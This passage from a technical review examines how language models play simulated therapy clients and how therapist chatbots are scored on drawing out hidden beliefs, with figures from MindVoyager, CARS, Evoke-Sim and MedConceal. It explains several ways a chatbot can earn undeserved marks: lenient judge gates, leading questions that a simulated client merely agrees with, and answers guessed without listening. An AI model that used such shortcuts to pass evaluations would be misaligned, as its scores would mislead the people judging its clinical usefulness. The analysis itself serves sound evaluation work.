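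Kim and colleagues then tried to produce both traits by prompting. GPT-4o-mini played the clients and also rated them from 1 to 5. When the prompt asked for a realistic client, openness and metacognition (awareness of one's own thoughts) both averaged 5.0. When it asked for a client low in both, they still averaged 4.28 and 4.15. The exact figures deserve little weight because the model was judging its own output, but they are consistent with the human experts' complaints.

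Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compliance* that prompting fails because developers train language models to be agreeable, and that the remedy is to retrain the model that plays the client. They had a language model rewrite the client's replies in real counselling conversations at moments likely to provoke resistance, meaning behaviour that helps a client avoid disclosing what the counsellor asks for. Each session got at most one main episode of resistance, and the language model rewrote only the immediate reply and up to three turns after it. The team then trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on the resulting 1,849 sessions, of which 1,761 contained resistance. In a second stage, they used marks from human experts to reward Qwen3-8B for reasoning plausibly about the client's motives before replying.

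Such training may produce more convincing refusals, but it doesn't control which beliefs the client has available when he does answer. A client who refuses twice and then recites his core belief is still a poor test of how well the chatbot explores his beliefs.

### Removing the beliefs from the prompt

MindVoyager leaves hidden beliefs out of the client model's prompt, so the model cannot recite them. Kim and colleagues call this masking. A gate, here an LLM judge with a pass mark, controls when the missing material is put back.

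1. The system separates the external elements (situations and the client's reactions to them) from the internal ones (beliefs, coping strategies and history). The client's prompt has room for three situations.
2. Before the session, the system masks every internal element. An open client starts with all three situations, a closed client with one.
3. Every four turns, GPT-4o-mini rates the rapport between client and therapist from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more unlocks one further situation.
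4. GPT-4o-mini also rates the therapist's questions from 1 to 5, after every turn if the client has high metacognition and after every two turns if it is low. A score of 4 or more unlocks the entire internal diagram at once.
5. The session ends after 15 turns at the latest.

The number of situations marked "unknown" in the client model's prompt signals how much rapport there is. If two are unknown, the client should be vague or defensive. If only one is, it may say more but should still hesitate.

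In step 4, metacognition amounts to the number of chances the therapist model gets. A 15-turn session has room for fifteen question checks if they come every turn and seven if they come every other turn. For their hardest setting, Kim and colleagues also give an interval of three turns, which leaves five. If every check had an independent probability p of passing, the internal diagram would open in a session with n checks with probability

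1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 96% with fifteen checks, 79% with seven and 67% with five, even though the therapist model is equally skilled in all three cases. Real checks are not independent, because the judge rereads the conversation each time. Still, a single generous mark unlocks everything the client was withholding, and frequent checks make such a mark more likely.

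Under the rapport check's prompt, the judge scores the client's behaviour, including emotional expression, depth of self-reflection and engagement. A score of 4 requires "authentic vulnerability" and exploration that the client starts unprompted. The client therefore has to open up before it gains access to more situations it could disclose, even though it is instructed to stay guarded. A client model that opens up despite those instructions will unlock its own situations, however poor the therapist.

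The question check rates the therapist, but a score of 4 requires questions that lead to a clear shift in the client's self-awareness. Until the gate opens, the client's core belief is not in the prompt, so the client must improvise any insight it shows. The judge may then reward the therapist model for an insight unrelated to the key.

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on existing recordings of good and bad counselling by humans. It scored the good sessions higher, with averages of 3.61 against 2.24 for rapport and 2.87 against 2.18 for the quality of the therapist's utterances. The average good session fell short of the pass mark on both scales, and by more than a point on utterance quality, the scale closest to the question check. Yet chatbots uncovered the whole diagram in 45% to 98% of sessions on the hardest setting. Repeated checks probably explain some of this. The judge may also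 give higher scores to the way language models phrase their questions.

Unlocking everything at once is convenient, but it loses information. A good question about the man's drinking would also unlock his coping strategy with his family, which the therapist may never have asked about. Unlocking a belief also doesn't mean that the client will say it. It only adds the text to the prompt, and the conversation may end before the client uses it.

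Sample conversations show another way the therapist model can get information the client hasn't disclosed. Alex, who has the same history of substance abuse and rehab as the man who missed his alarm, dreads his cousin's wedding. In one version he is closed and unaware, and begins by saying that he doesn't really know why he has come. The therapist model replies that he mentioned the wedding, which he hadn't. That detail presumably came from the intake information. An evaluator should exclude from the comparison anything the therapist model received in advance.

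Three psychological experts compared MindVoyager's clients with PATIENT-Ψ's for human-likeness. They preferred MindVoyager in 72% of comparisons for easy clients, 82% for normal ones and 92% for hard ones. Sabour and colleagues likewise saw realism drop when they put their client's whole profile into the prompt, so masking apparently makes clients more lifelike. The experts' comparisons don't test whether the gate opens at the right moments.

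### Resistance that depends on what the therapist says

A real client may also refuse because of something the therapist has just done. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) noticed in *When Clients Stop Following* that simulated clients often switch from resistance to compliance within a few turns, whatever the counsellor does. Their simulator, CARS, checks each counsellor turn against the client's beliefs to decide whether the client should resist.

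A CARS client has two diagrams. The main one comes from PATIENT-Ψ-CM. GPT-5.4 uses it to generate a life story and then a second, session-specific diagram of the client's beliefs about counselling. These beliefs cover six topics: how sessions run, problem solving and homework, goals, identifying thoughts, changing them, and the relationship with the therapist. Each entry has an automatic thought and an intermediate belief that includes an "if X, then Y" assumption.

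In an invented example, the man who missed his alarm holds the assumption "If I agree to a plan, I will break it and look weak." A chatbot proposes a strict morning routine. The client model identifies the topic as homework, finds that this assumption applies, and checks whether the chatbot's approach confirms the client's fear. A strict routine does, so his goal shifts to defence, and he might say that he has tried all that before. If the chatbot had asked him to choose one small thing and said that a bad day wouldn't count against him, it would not have confirmed his fear. His reply would then depend on his mood and on the kind of counsellor he prefers. If the topic had touched none of his beliefs about counselling, he would have cooperated by default.

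The client model also keeps an emotion score between 0 and 100, and the client walks out if it drops very low.

Resistance of this kind can also reveal a client's beliefs. An attentive therapist can learn something about control from the remark about having tried it all before, which a polite yes would have hidden. MindVoyager's client has no belief to share until it has been won over, whereas a CARS client may reveal one by refusing. The CARS client's behavior seems closer to therapy, where the way a client turns down a suggestion is often evidence of what they believe.

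Four CBT experts rated 120 dialogues in which one of four language models played the client. Most of their scores were between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5.

| What the experts judged | MiniMax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-v3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance matches the intended type | 4.05 | 3.87 | 3.81 | 3.37 |
| Timing and intensity fit the context | 4.16 | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.70 |
| Reasoning is coherent | 3.64 | 4.41 | 3.96 | 3.38 |
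| Emotional changes are plausible | 3.94 | 4.27 | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Emotional changes predicted as humans judged them | 78.6% | 81.3% | 74.2% | 76.3% |

Reasoning is DeepSeek's strongest dimension but MiniMax's weakest, though Qin and colleagues call it the strongest dimension without that distinction. MiniMax still produced the most convincing resistance. Evidently a model can reason well about a client's beliefs without replying as convincingly. In a test, the reply is what matters, because the therapist model receives nothing else.

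None of the five measures checks whether the main diagram showed in what the client said, so the ratings are better evidence that CARS can simulate resistance than that it can supply an answer key. A chatbot that discovers the man's fear of breaking plans, which belongs to the second diagram, has understood something true about him, but a scorer who looks only at the main diagram would give it no credit. Qin and colleagues also concede that CARS may not cover passive withdrawal. This is a serious gap in a test of exploration, because a client who goes quiet gives the therapist less to work with than one who argues. They developed CARS mainly to compare counselling models, and found that general-purpose models earned high marks from an LLM judge while avoiding the client's resistance.

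### Releasing one item at a time

The simulated clients in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reveal information more sparingly than MindVoyager's do. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit, in this case smoking. The key is therefore a list of motives and obstacles instead of a CBT diagram, but the problem of disclosure is the same.

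The team used GPT-5.2 to extract profiles from the transcripts of real smokers who had talked to a counselling chatbot, and kept 83. Each profile covers the person's background, motivations for change, barriers to it and possible next steps. In their simulator, Evoke-Sim, the client model starts with only the background. After each counsellor turn, language models classify what the counsellor asked for and how, and fixed rules then determine whether the client should reveal one new item, reveal nothing new or refuse. The counsellor has to ask for the kind of item it wants. If it asks for three or more kinds at once, the client reveals nothing new, and if it confronts the client or tries to persuade them, the client refuses or defends smoking.

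The conversation has to pass through three stages. In the first, the counsellor must draw out at least one motivation and one barrier. In the second, the client's remarks must come to favour change, which the simulator measures over the last ten labels attached to them:

change score = labels for change − labels against change.

The third stage begins when the score reaches 3, and the client can then discuss next steps and commit to one. The client ends the conversation early if the first stage takes more than ten client turns, if the counsellor keeps pressing for next steps too soon, or if the score falls to a floor between −3 and −6.

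Zhu and colleagues compared Evoke-Sim with a simulated client that had the whole profile from the start. They paired each client with three chatbot counsellors. MINA was a deliberately bad counsellor, instructed to persuade and confront. MIBot was an existing motivational interviewing chatbot. MI-Evoke used MIBot's prompt but also received the signals Evoke-Sim uses to track the client's state. All six pairings used the same 83 profiles and the same language model.

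| Counsellor | Drew out a motivation and a barrier: whole profile visible | The same: controlled release | Client committed to change: whole profile visible | The same: controlled release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINA | 92% | 49% | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 95% | 100% | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When the whole profile was visible, even the counsellor designed to perform badly got 89% of simulated clients to commit. MINA and MIBot differed by 3 percentage points in how often they drew out both a motivation and a barrier. The difference grew to 51 percentage points when the release of profile information was controlled.

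Some of this separation follows from the rules. Evoke-Sim refuses counsellors who confront, and MINA is instructed to confront, so MINA's failure confirms that the rules work, but it doesn't show that smokers behave this way. The near-perfect result for MI-Evoke calls for even more caution, because that counsellor had information about the client's state that no therapist would have. The comparison between MINA and MIBot is fairer, because neither had that information.

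Counsellors with similar totals can draw out different kinds of information. With controlled release, MIBot drew out 45% of the hidden items and MI-Evoke 46%. But MIBot's clients revealed 90% of their barriers and 32% of their motivations, while MI-Evoke's revealed 49% and 47%. An answer key for CBT has the same weakness if every box counts equally, because a chatbot could reach a respectable total by eliciting situations and coping strategies but no core beliefs.

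Zhu and colleagues also plotted the share of hidden items that clients had revealed by each turn. Clients with the whole profile visible revealed as much as 20% within the first few turns, far more than the real smokers did. Evoke-Sim's clients disclosed more slowly and had revealed less by the end. Both kinds of client revealed less to MINA than to the other counsellors. These clients ran on GPT-5.2, a much later model than the one in MindVoyager's preliminary study, so newer models still tend to reveal too much too soon.

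### Facts that are in nobody's profile

A simulated client can withhold its hidden beliefs perfectly and still ruin the comparison by inventing facts. Zhu and colleagues had an LLM judge mark every client turn that introduced a fact missing from the profile items visible at that point. MIBot was the counsellor throughout, and the human clients were the smokers from its original conversations. Human clients introduced such facts in 7% of turns, simulated clients given the whole profile in 55%, and Evoke-Sim's clients in 47%.

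Controlled release thus closed about a sixth of the gap. Giving the model one relevant item at a time may keep it closer to the profile, even though a client with less information must fill in more details itself. The improvement could be larger than measured, because Evoke-Sim's clients faced a stricter standard. A remark that matched a still-hidden item would have counted as invented for them, but as grounded for a client with the whole profile.

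The 7% figure for human clients is less comparable because a language model had extracted the profiles from these same conversations, so nearly everything the smokers said was bound to be in them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real clients also say spontaneous or inconsistent things, and that the extracted profiles may be incomplete. The 7% is best read as a measure of what the extraction missed, not of how often people make things up in counselling.

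A simulated client can hardly avoid inventing some facts. A therapist might ask the man who missed his alarm what he does for a living or what his girlfriend is called, and a diagram of eight boxes doesn't include either. It is harmless for him to say that he works in a warehouse, but an invented fact that bears on a belief is a problem.

Suppose the chatbot asks the client how his family reacted to his drinking, and he says that his father always told him he would never amount to anything. His diagram doesn't mention a father, so the client model has invented this detail, but it is plausible and a good therapist would take it seriously. If the chatbot concludes that he sees himself as a failure, it has reasoned well from what it heard, but the scorer marks it wrong because the belief in the key is "I am out of control". If the chatbot then works on the sense of failure, it loses marks for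 targeting too.

A chatbot can also get marks it doesn't deserve when the client invents an answer. Suppose the core belief is masked and the chatbot asks the client what a lost morning means about him. The client model has to improvise from the situation and the automatic thought. Like a chatbot guessing the key without using the conversation, it will tend to pick the belief that language models usually pair with such a morning. If that belief happens to match the hidden one, the transcript will show a successful elicitation even though the gate never opened. If it doesn't match and the gate opens later, the client will contradict himself, and the chatbot can't determine which statement counts.

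Errors like these would matter less if they lowered every chatbot's score equally, but they fall hardest on the ones that listen. Imagine a chatbot that names the right belief in 90% of sessions when the client keeps to the diagram, and never when the client invents evidence for a different belief. A second chatbot ignores the client and always gives the likeliest answer, which is right 60% of the time. If the client invents misleading evidence in a share c of sessions, the attentive chatbot scores

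0.9 × (1 − c),

and the guesser still scores 0.6. Once c exceeds one third, the guesser comes out ahead.

The 47% and 55% that Zhu and colleagues found are not values of c, because they count turns instead of sessions and include harmless facts along with misleading ones. To estimate c, someone would have to compare the transcripts with the key and mark the invented statements that point to a different belief. Evaluators could then report scores with and without the affected sessions.

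Reducing the need for improvisation would also help. PATIENT-Ψ's prompt ends by telling the client to respond "regardless of the specific questions asked", which makes it hard to leave a question unanswered. CARS forbids the client to fabricate information. It also sets out the client's job, family, health and daily life before the session, so an author can check these additions against the diagram. The instructions for this step usefully tell the model not to assume that a new detail has had a strong negative influence on the client if the diagram doesn't cover it. The man could have a father, but not one whose contempt would explain all his problems. When a question goes beyond what the author has prepared, the client could be allowed to say that he doesn't know, as Kim and colleagues' experts say real clients often do.

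## Scoring whether the chatbot draws the beliefs out

An evaluator can check for elicitation using the gate, which records when the client model gained access to a hidden belief, or the transcript, which shows whether the client voiced it. MindVoyager's main score comes from the gate.

### The exposure rate

Kim and colleagues call this score the Cognitive Diagram Exposure Rate. It is

exposure rate = sessions in which every hidden element was opened / all sessions.

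A session counts only if it opens the whole internal part of the diagram and all three situations. If one situation stays masked, the session scores the same as one in which nothing opened.

Kim and colleagues tested six therapist models from 2024, including Camel, a small model trained on counselling dialogues. GPT-4o-mini played clients at three levels of difficulty, from easy ones, who were open and self-aware, to hard ones, who were neither.

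| Therapist model | Hard: all situations opened | Hard: internal part opened | Hard: everything opened | Easy: everything opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 97.96% | 97.96% | 100% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 95.92% | 97.96% | 93.88% | 97.96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.67% | 67.35% | 61.22% | 91.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.80% | 65.31% | 57.14% | 79.59% |
| Camel | 93.88% | 59.18% | 55.10% | 77.55% |
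| GPT-4o | 79.59% | 51.02% | 44.90% | 65.31% |

These percentages are all consistent with 98 sessions per cell, so 44.90% would be 44 sessions and 97.96% would be 96. With samples of that size, the gap between the top two models and the other four is too large to be chance, but the ten-point gap between Camel and GPT-4o could easily be chance.

GPT-4o did worse than the smaller model in its family at every level, which surprised Kim and colleagues. It was also among the models that varied their strategies most from client to client. Claude-3.5-Haiku varied its strategies least and came second on the hard set. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but a therapist model can evidently get a high exposure rate without adapting to the client.

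Newer models have superseded all six, and there appears to be no published rerun of MindVoyager with models from 2026. The table is therefore useful for seeing how the metric behaves, but it is a poor guide to how well current chatbots explore.

### What a pass mark of 4 lets through

The gate opens based on GPT-4o-mini's scores, so the exposure rate is a judge rating converted to pass or fail. A session counts as a success even if the gate opens on the fifteenth turn, when the client has no turn left to voice the belief. Kim and colleagues also compared what came out in the sessions with the answer key, and concluded that opening the diagram is relatively easy but getting the client to elaborate on it is hard.

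The rapport check seems to have been very lenient. A hard client has two situations still to open, and a 15-turn session has room for three rapport checks, so two of the three must reach 4. The judge's prompt describes a score of 4 as typical of 15–20% of sessions and a 5 as typical of 5–10%. Suppose each check passed with a probability of 0.3, the top of that range. If the checks were independent, at least two of three would pass in

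3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

of sessions. If the three checks always agreed with each other, the figure would be 30%. The therapist models actually opened all the situations in 80% to 100% of hard sessions. Either the chatbots built rapport far better than the prompt's author thought typical, or the judge was much more generous than its own scale. The second is likelier, especially since this check rates how openly the client talks, and the client was a language model with a tendency to talk openly.

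Kim and colleagues' validation of the judge can't settle the matter. The judge gave good human counselling higher average scores than bad, but a gate depends on how many sessions reach 4, and an average only limits that number. Every score of 4 or more lies at least 3 points above the minimum of 1, so if the mean is m,

share of scores at 4 or above ≤ (m − 1) / 3.

The average utterance scores were 2.87 for good sessions and 2.18 for bad ones, so anywhere from none to 62% of the good sessions and none to 39% of the bad ones could have passed by scoring 4 or more. For rapport, the good sessions averaged 3.61, which with whole-number scores means at least 30% passed. The bad sessions averaged 2.24, so up to 41% of them could have passed. Kim and colleagues could have answered the question by reporting the share of good and bad sessions that passed.

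Frequent checks explain less of the high exposure rates than they would if the checks were independent. GPT-4o opened the internal part in 51% of hard sessions, which had room for five or seven checks. At the same pass rate, fifteen independent checks in an easy session would have opened it in 78% to 88% of cases, but the reported figure is 65%. Passes apparently cluster, so a session that has failed several checks is likely to fail the next. Some easy sessions may also have ended early, since the client can leave once it considers its problem solved.

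Han, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConceal*, describe a more thorough audit of a gate. Their simulated patients have medical complaints and hide concerns such as a fear of side effects or worry about the cost. GPT-5-mini scores each clinician turn on ten features, including how well it responds to emotion and invites concerns. A statistical model turns these scores into a probability p for each concern separately. The gate then updates a running total of evidence E,

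new E = 0.65 × old E + 0.35 × p,

and opens that one concern when E reaches a threshold, or stays above a lower one for several turns. One good question is less likely to open it by luck than in MindVoyager, because the earlier turns still count for 65% of the total.

An annotator who couldn't see the gate's decisions judged 80 single turns and agreed with the gate on 86.3% of them (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was 0.725). In 20 of 24 complete dialogues, the annotator also picked the same turn as the gate for the first disclosure. The audit used only one annotator, but it tested the decision that the score depends on.

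Han and colleagues also varied the threshold. When they raised it from 0.20 to 0.25, Doctor-R1, a model trained for clinical questioning, brought out 15.6% of concerns instead of 34.8%, and Qwen-3.5-9B brought out 25.0% instead of 43.1%. Qwen stayed ahead, but a small change in an arbitrary setting roughly halved both rates. An exposure rate of 45% or 98% therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports results for stricter and looser thresholds.

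### Counting what the client has said

A finer measure scores each element separately. For element i of the key, let dᵢ be 1 if the client has voiced it and 0 otherwise. The disclosure rate for core beliefs is the average of dᵢ over all the core beliefs in the test, and intermediate beliefs, coping strategies and history each have a rate defined the same way. Unlike the all-or-nothing exposure rate, these rates show which kinds of element a chatbot tends to miss.

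They need a gate that opens elements one at a time, and MindVoyager's gate doesn't do that. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), each hidden fact has its own opening condition and its own trust threshold. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when they are dismissive. For the man who missed his alarm, such a gate might open the fact about rehab when the chatbot asks about his past with alcohol, and open his belief about control when it asks what his bad days have in common.

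Evaluators also need a scorer who reads what the client said. *Words Caught in the Heart* (2026) divides each hidden item into claims and counts the item as disclosed only when the client's own utterances have supported all of them. It doesn't accept the client model's report of how much it has disclosed. For example, the man's history contains two claims, that he abused drugs or alcohol and that he went through rehab. If he mentions the drinking on his fourth turn and rehab on his ninth, the history counts as disclosed on the ninth.

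It may be worth recording partial disclosure separately. In *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), a language model grades each client utterance on three levels of self-disclosure, based on how willing the client is to reveal something. A remark about mental health can still get the lowest grade if the client is deflecting. A scale like this would distinguish "I've had some trouble with drink, who hasn't" from an account of the week before rehab, even though both belong in the same box of the diagram.

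Han and colleagues' results show why any score for naming the beliefs should be reported with a per-element rate for drawing them out. With eight turns each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew out 52.2% of the hidden concerns and GPT-5.2 drew out 24.7%, yet the lists of concerns they submitted afterwards were almost equally accurate (F1 of 0.503 and 0.485). The 159 human clinicians, whose conversations averaged about eight turns, drew out 55.8%. In 54.0% of GPT-5.2's cases, 27.0% of Claude's and 22.7% of the clinicians', a submitted concern was correct even though the gate had opened none.

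They read GPT-5.2's figure as a sign of guessing after the fact. That is probably right in many cases, but their matching rules told the judge to accept a submitted concern only if the patient had stated evidence for it. If the judge followed that rule, the patient had revealed something while the gate was still closed, and GPT-5.2 was right to notice it. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out which happened. Gate records can also miss a disclosure that took place.

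### How soon, and who said it first

The number of turns before the first disclosure distinguishes a chatbot that finds the belief on turn 4 from one that finds it by chance on turn 14. A longer conversation alone can make up for weak questioning. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, drew out 52.0% of concerns with eight turns and 94.4% with up to 20.

Averages of this kind are easy to get wrong, because sessions without any disclosure have no first turn. Han and colleagues' second task, in which the clinician had to address the patient's main concern, shows the danger. With eight turns available, GPT-5.2 needed 5.04 turns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 5.24, so GPT-5.2 seems slightly faster. But GPT-5.2 succeeded in 7.7% of cases and Claude in 29.3%, and the averages cover only the successes. Counting each failure as the full eight turns gives

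GPT-5.2: 0.077 × 5.04 + 0.923 × 8 = 7.8 turns
Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.293 × 5.24 + 0.707 × 8 = 7.2 turns.

The order reverses. Disclosure times for core beliefs need the same correction. Without it, a chatbot can look quick because it succeeds only with clients who would have disclosed them to anyone.

A chatbot that draws out beliefs sooner also isn't always better. If it gets every client's core belief on turn 2, the simulated clients probably disclose too easily. *Words Caught in the Heart* evaluates clients against a reference dialogue, so a client who discloses too early is as wrong as one who discloses too late.

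Another measure is whether the client or the therapist stated each belief first. For each belief, the scorer marks the first client turn and the first therapist turn that state it, and counts the belief as client-first if the client's turn comes earlier. This requires only a transcript, the key and a judge that reads the turns in order, but MindVoyager's exposure rate doesn't account for who stated the belief first.

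### A leading question

Suppose the man who missed his alarm is one of the easy clients, with his situations visible and his beliefs masked. The chatbot asks what happened, and he says he slept through the alarm and the day was ruined by then. It asks what he did next, and he says he called in sick and started drinking. On its third turn the chatbot says, "It sounds as though, deep down, you believe you're out of control. Does that fit?" He answers, "Yeah, I guess so." The chatbot praises his insight and suggests putting the alarm clock across the room. He says he'll try that, and the session ends after four turns.

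The chatbot has stated his core belief exactly as it stands in the key. He has never stated it.

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | Success if the judge gives the third turn a 4 | One pass opens the whole internal diagram |
| Disclosure per element, if agreement counts | 1 of 4 internal elements | He agreed to the core belief; his rules, coping and history never came up |
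| Disclosure per element, in his own words | 0 of 4 | "Yeah, I guess so" contains no belief |
| Turns to first disclosure of the core belief | 3 if agreement counts; otherwise not reached in four turns | The same dispute about what counts |
| Who voiced it first | The chatbot | It named the belief before he had said anything like it |

The judge could well give the third turn a 4, because a client who has just agreed to a statement about his deepest beliefs can look as if his self-awareness has shifted. Han and colleagues' gate may have a similar weakness, because it depends partly on how much the clinician's words overlap with the text of the hidden concern. Han and colleagues do block the shortcut of asking for the benchmark's own categories by name. The equivalent in CBT would be asking a client whether he feels helpless, unlovable or worthless. The chatbot in the example would get past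 this rule because it named one belief in ordinary language.

His agreement is very weak evidence, because while the belief is masked, his answer can only reflect the situation, the conversation so far and the general readiness to agree that Kim and colleagues' experts noticed in simulated clients. *PsyInterviewee* (2026) calls simulated interviewees "adaptive but vulnerable" when they respond to the interviewer but absorb unsupported clinical information from the interviewer's assumptions. Sabour and colleagues tell their LLM judge to treat it as a sign of artificiality when a client repeats therapeutic language back to the therapist.

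Even if the client model has the full diagram, how much a yes is worth depends on how often the client would also say yes to something false. By the same reasoning as for rival formulations,

odds after a yes = odds before × P(yes | belief in the key) / P(yes | belief not in the key).

If he agrees with true suggestions 95% of the time and with false ones 80% of the time, the fraction is about 1.19. A belief that was 50% likely before the question is then 54% likely after he agrees.

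An evaluator can measure this by stopping the session after the second turn and making copies of it. In one copy the chatbot suggests that he believes he is out of control, in another that he believes he is a failure, and in a third that he expects people to leave him. If he agrees every time, no agreement from this client should count. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) describes a similar test on simulated witnesses in legal cases. The evaluators asked a cooperative witness one accusing question from a standard point in the session, then graded how far the witness accepted it, with 1 for partial or qualified acceptance and 2 for full acceptance. "Yeah, I guess so" would probably get a 1. An LLM judge and human annotators agreed on 91.8% of 49 responses, so this kind of acceptance seems fairly easy to score.

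People are suggestible too, so a perfectly resistant client would be unrealistic. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), participants watched a video of a robbery, and a chatbot asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot. When a participant confirmed the false detail, the chatbot told them they were right and elaborated on it. A therapy chatbot does much the same thing when it asks a leading question about what a client believes about himself, then praises his "insight" when he agrees.

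Scoring every suggestion as a failure would still be a mistake. CBT therapists often offer a tentative formulation and ask the client to correct it, and a client with little awareness of his own thinking may need someone else to put it into words first. Suppose the client had answered, "Not out of control, exactly. I'm fine until something slips, and then I can't stop it." He has corrected the chatbot and added a condition it hadn't mentioned, which is much better evidence than a yes. A scorer could record this as a prompted disclosure, separate from beliefs the client voiced first, and give no credit for plain agreement. If the belief was still masked, though, the client model may have made up even a good correction.

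### The cost of asking

A chatbot could raise all these scores by asking more and pressing harder. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) write in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* that aggressive probing may damage rapport, while too much validation may keep a clinician from ever reaching a diagnosis. In Kim and colleagues' sessions, the therapist models leaned towards validation. Questions made up a smaller share of their turns than other kinds of strategy, and reflecting the client's emotions was the most or second most common strategy for five of the six models.

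There is some evidence that a chatbot can ask more questions without becoming less patient-centred. Schmidgall and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on simulated patients who released critical facts only after rapport and targeted questions. They compared it with the untrained version in 60 pairs of conversations, with psychiatrists playing the patients and deciding turn by turn whether the model had earned a disclosure. The trained model took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained one. It took a better history, and the psychiatrists also credited it with more of the recommended patient-centred behaviours (82.0% against 65.2%).

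The results for the relationship are less clear. Of the 18 clinical skills that independent psychiatrists rated, fostering the relationship was the only one without a statistically significant gain. A scale of therapeutic alliance showed no difference either, but it applied to only 21 of the pairs. In addition, the patients were colleagues playing a part who had agreed to sit through the interview, and a distressed person might not stay for 60 turns.

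When simulated patients replaced the psychiatrists, the trained model's median interview shrank from 60 turns to 16, and its advantage over the untrained version grew from 0.21 to 0.34 on an LLM judge's 0-to-1 scale. A test with simulated clients can therefore make a thorough questioner look more efficient and more effective than it is with people.

Part of the reason may be that people keep their discomfort to themselves. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares human and simulated participants in research interviews. The AI interviewer with the best coverage asked about every subtopic and probed when answers were thin. Both kinds of participant grew frustrated with repeated questions. But when a question made them uncomfortable, humans more often left a note in the survey afterwards, whereas simulated participants told the interviewer, who then moved on. Simulated clients may therefore tell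 a chatbot about discomfort that real clients would not mention to it.

Warmth and questioning may both encourage clients to disclose. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) examined about 119,000 utterances and found that clients disclosed more after a therapist turn that showed empathy, and also after one that asked an exploratory question. Rapport from earlier sessions made no detectable difference. These findings are associations based on language-model ratings, but they are more consistent with a gate that responds to the therapist's latest turns than with one that responds to patience alone.

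An evaluator can at least show the downside by reporting how many questions the chatbot asked for each belief disclosed and how many clients left early. The CARS client can walk out, so evaluators can already count early departures with it. If a chatbot loses a third of its clients and elicits the belief in 90% of completed sessions, it has elicited the belief in 60% of all sessions. A gentler chatbot that loses no clients and elicits the belief in 60% of its sessions has the same overall rate.

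## Scoring whether the chatbot names the right beliefs

A chatbot can misunderstand a client's beliefs about himself even when he states them. For example, the man who missed his alarm might say that he can't stop himself once something slips, and the chatbot might conclude that he has low self-esteem. To catch such errors, an evaluator needs the chatbot's statement of the client's beliefs and a way to compare it with the answer key.

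The most direct way to get that statement is to give the therapist model the trainee's task from PATIENT-Ψ-TRAINER, which is to fill in a blank diagram after the session without having seen the key. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts conducted 60 interviews with simulated patients, each of up to 16 exchanges, and wrote down their diagnostic hypotheses before they saw the source case. The key in that study is a diagnosis, but clinicians could write down beliefs in the same way, which would show how well a person does with the same clients as the chatbot.

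Few published scores measure a case formulation that the therapist model itself wrote. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 read conversations led by human experts. Kim and colleagues had a language model extract the beliefs from the finished dialogue. In the CCD-CBT system of Liu and colleagues, one agent keeps the diagram while another talks to the client. Because one party leads the conversation and another identifies the beliefs, a low score can come from poor questions, a client who didn't express the belief, or a model that missed it in the conversation.

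### Labels from a closed list

Core beliefs are easy to score when they come from a fixed list, because an evaluator can count matches. Precision is the share of the named beliefs that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's beliefs that the chatbot named. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × beliefs both named and in the key / (beliefs named + beliefs in the key).

The answer key for the man who missed his alarm has one core belief, "I am out of control". If the chatbot names both that belief and "I am a failure, loser", its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 2/3. If it names only the second belief, all three scores are 0.

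The same wrong answer earns full marks on the shorter list of three headings, because both beliefs count as "helpless". A high score on that list therefore doesn't show that the chatbot understood the client well enough to treat him.

Micro-F1 pools the labels from all clients before applying the F1 formula, so common beliefs dominate the score. Macro-F1 calculates a separate F1 for each belief and takes the mean, so a rare belief counts as much as a common one.

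Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 read each of the 40 conversations between experts and PATIENT-Ψ and select every core belief it found. Its macro-F1 was 0.80 for the three headings, 0.48 for the 19 finer beliefs, and 0.72 for the nine emotion categories.

A second column, headed "F1 (expert)", gives 0.77, 0.44 and 0.74 for the same three tasks. Wang and colleagues say only that these figures are based on the experts' inputs. The experts had filled in a diagram during each session, so the column probably scores their entries against the key. It could instead score GPT-4's selections against the experts' entries. The figures would then measure agreement between GPT-4 and the experts, and wouldn't directly show how well people do the tasks.

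If the likelier reading is right, clinicians who had questioned the client themselves scored only 0.44 on the finer beliefs. A chatbot that scored 0.45 would then match them, even though the score looks low. GPT-4's small lead over the experts means little with 40 conversations. GPT-4 also played the clients, so it was interpreting beliefs expressed in its own wording.

### A guesser that never meets the client

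Most clients in PATIENT-Ψ-CM come under "helpless" and many under "unlovable", so an evaluator should check what a fixed answer would score. Suppose a program answers "helpless and unlovable" for all 106 clients. It is right about "helpless" for 94 of them and about "unlovable" for 71, and it never finds the 15 who come under "worthless". Its scores are

helpless: 2 × 94 / (106 + 94) = 0.94
unlovable: 2 × 71 / (106 + 71) = 0.80
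worthless: 0
macro-F1: (0.94 + 0.80 + 0) / 3 = 0.58
micro-F1: 2 × (94 + 71) / (212 + 180) = 0.84.

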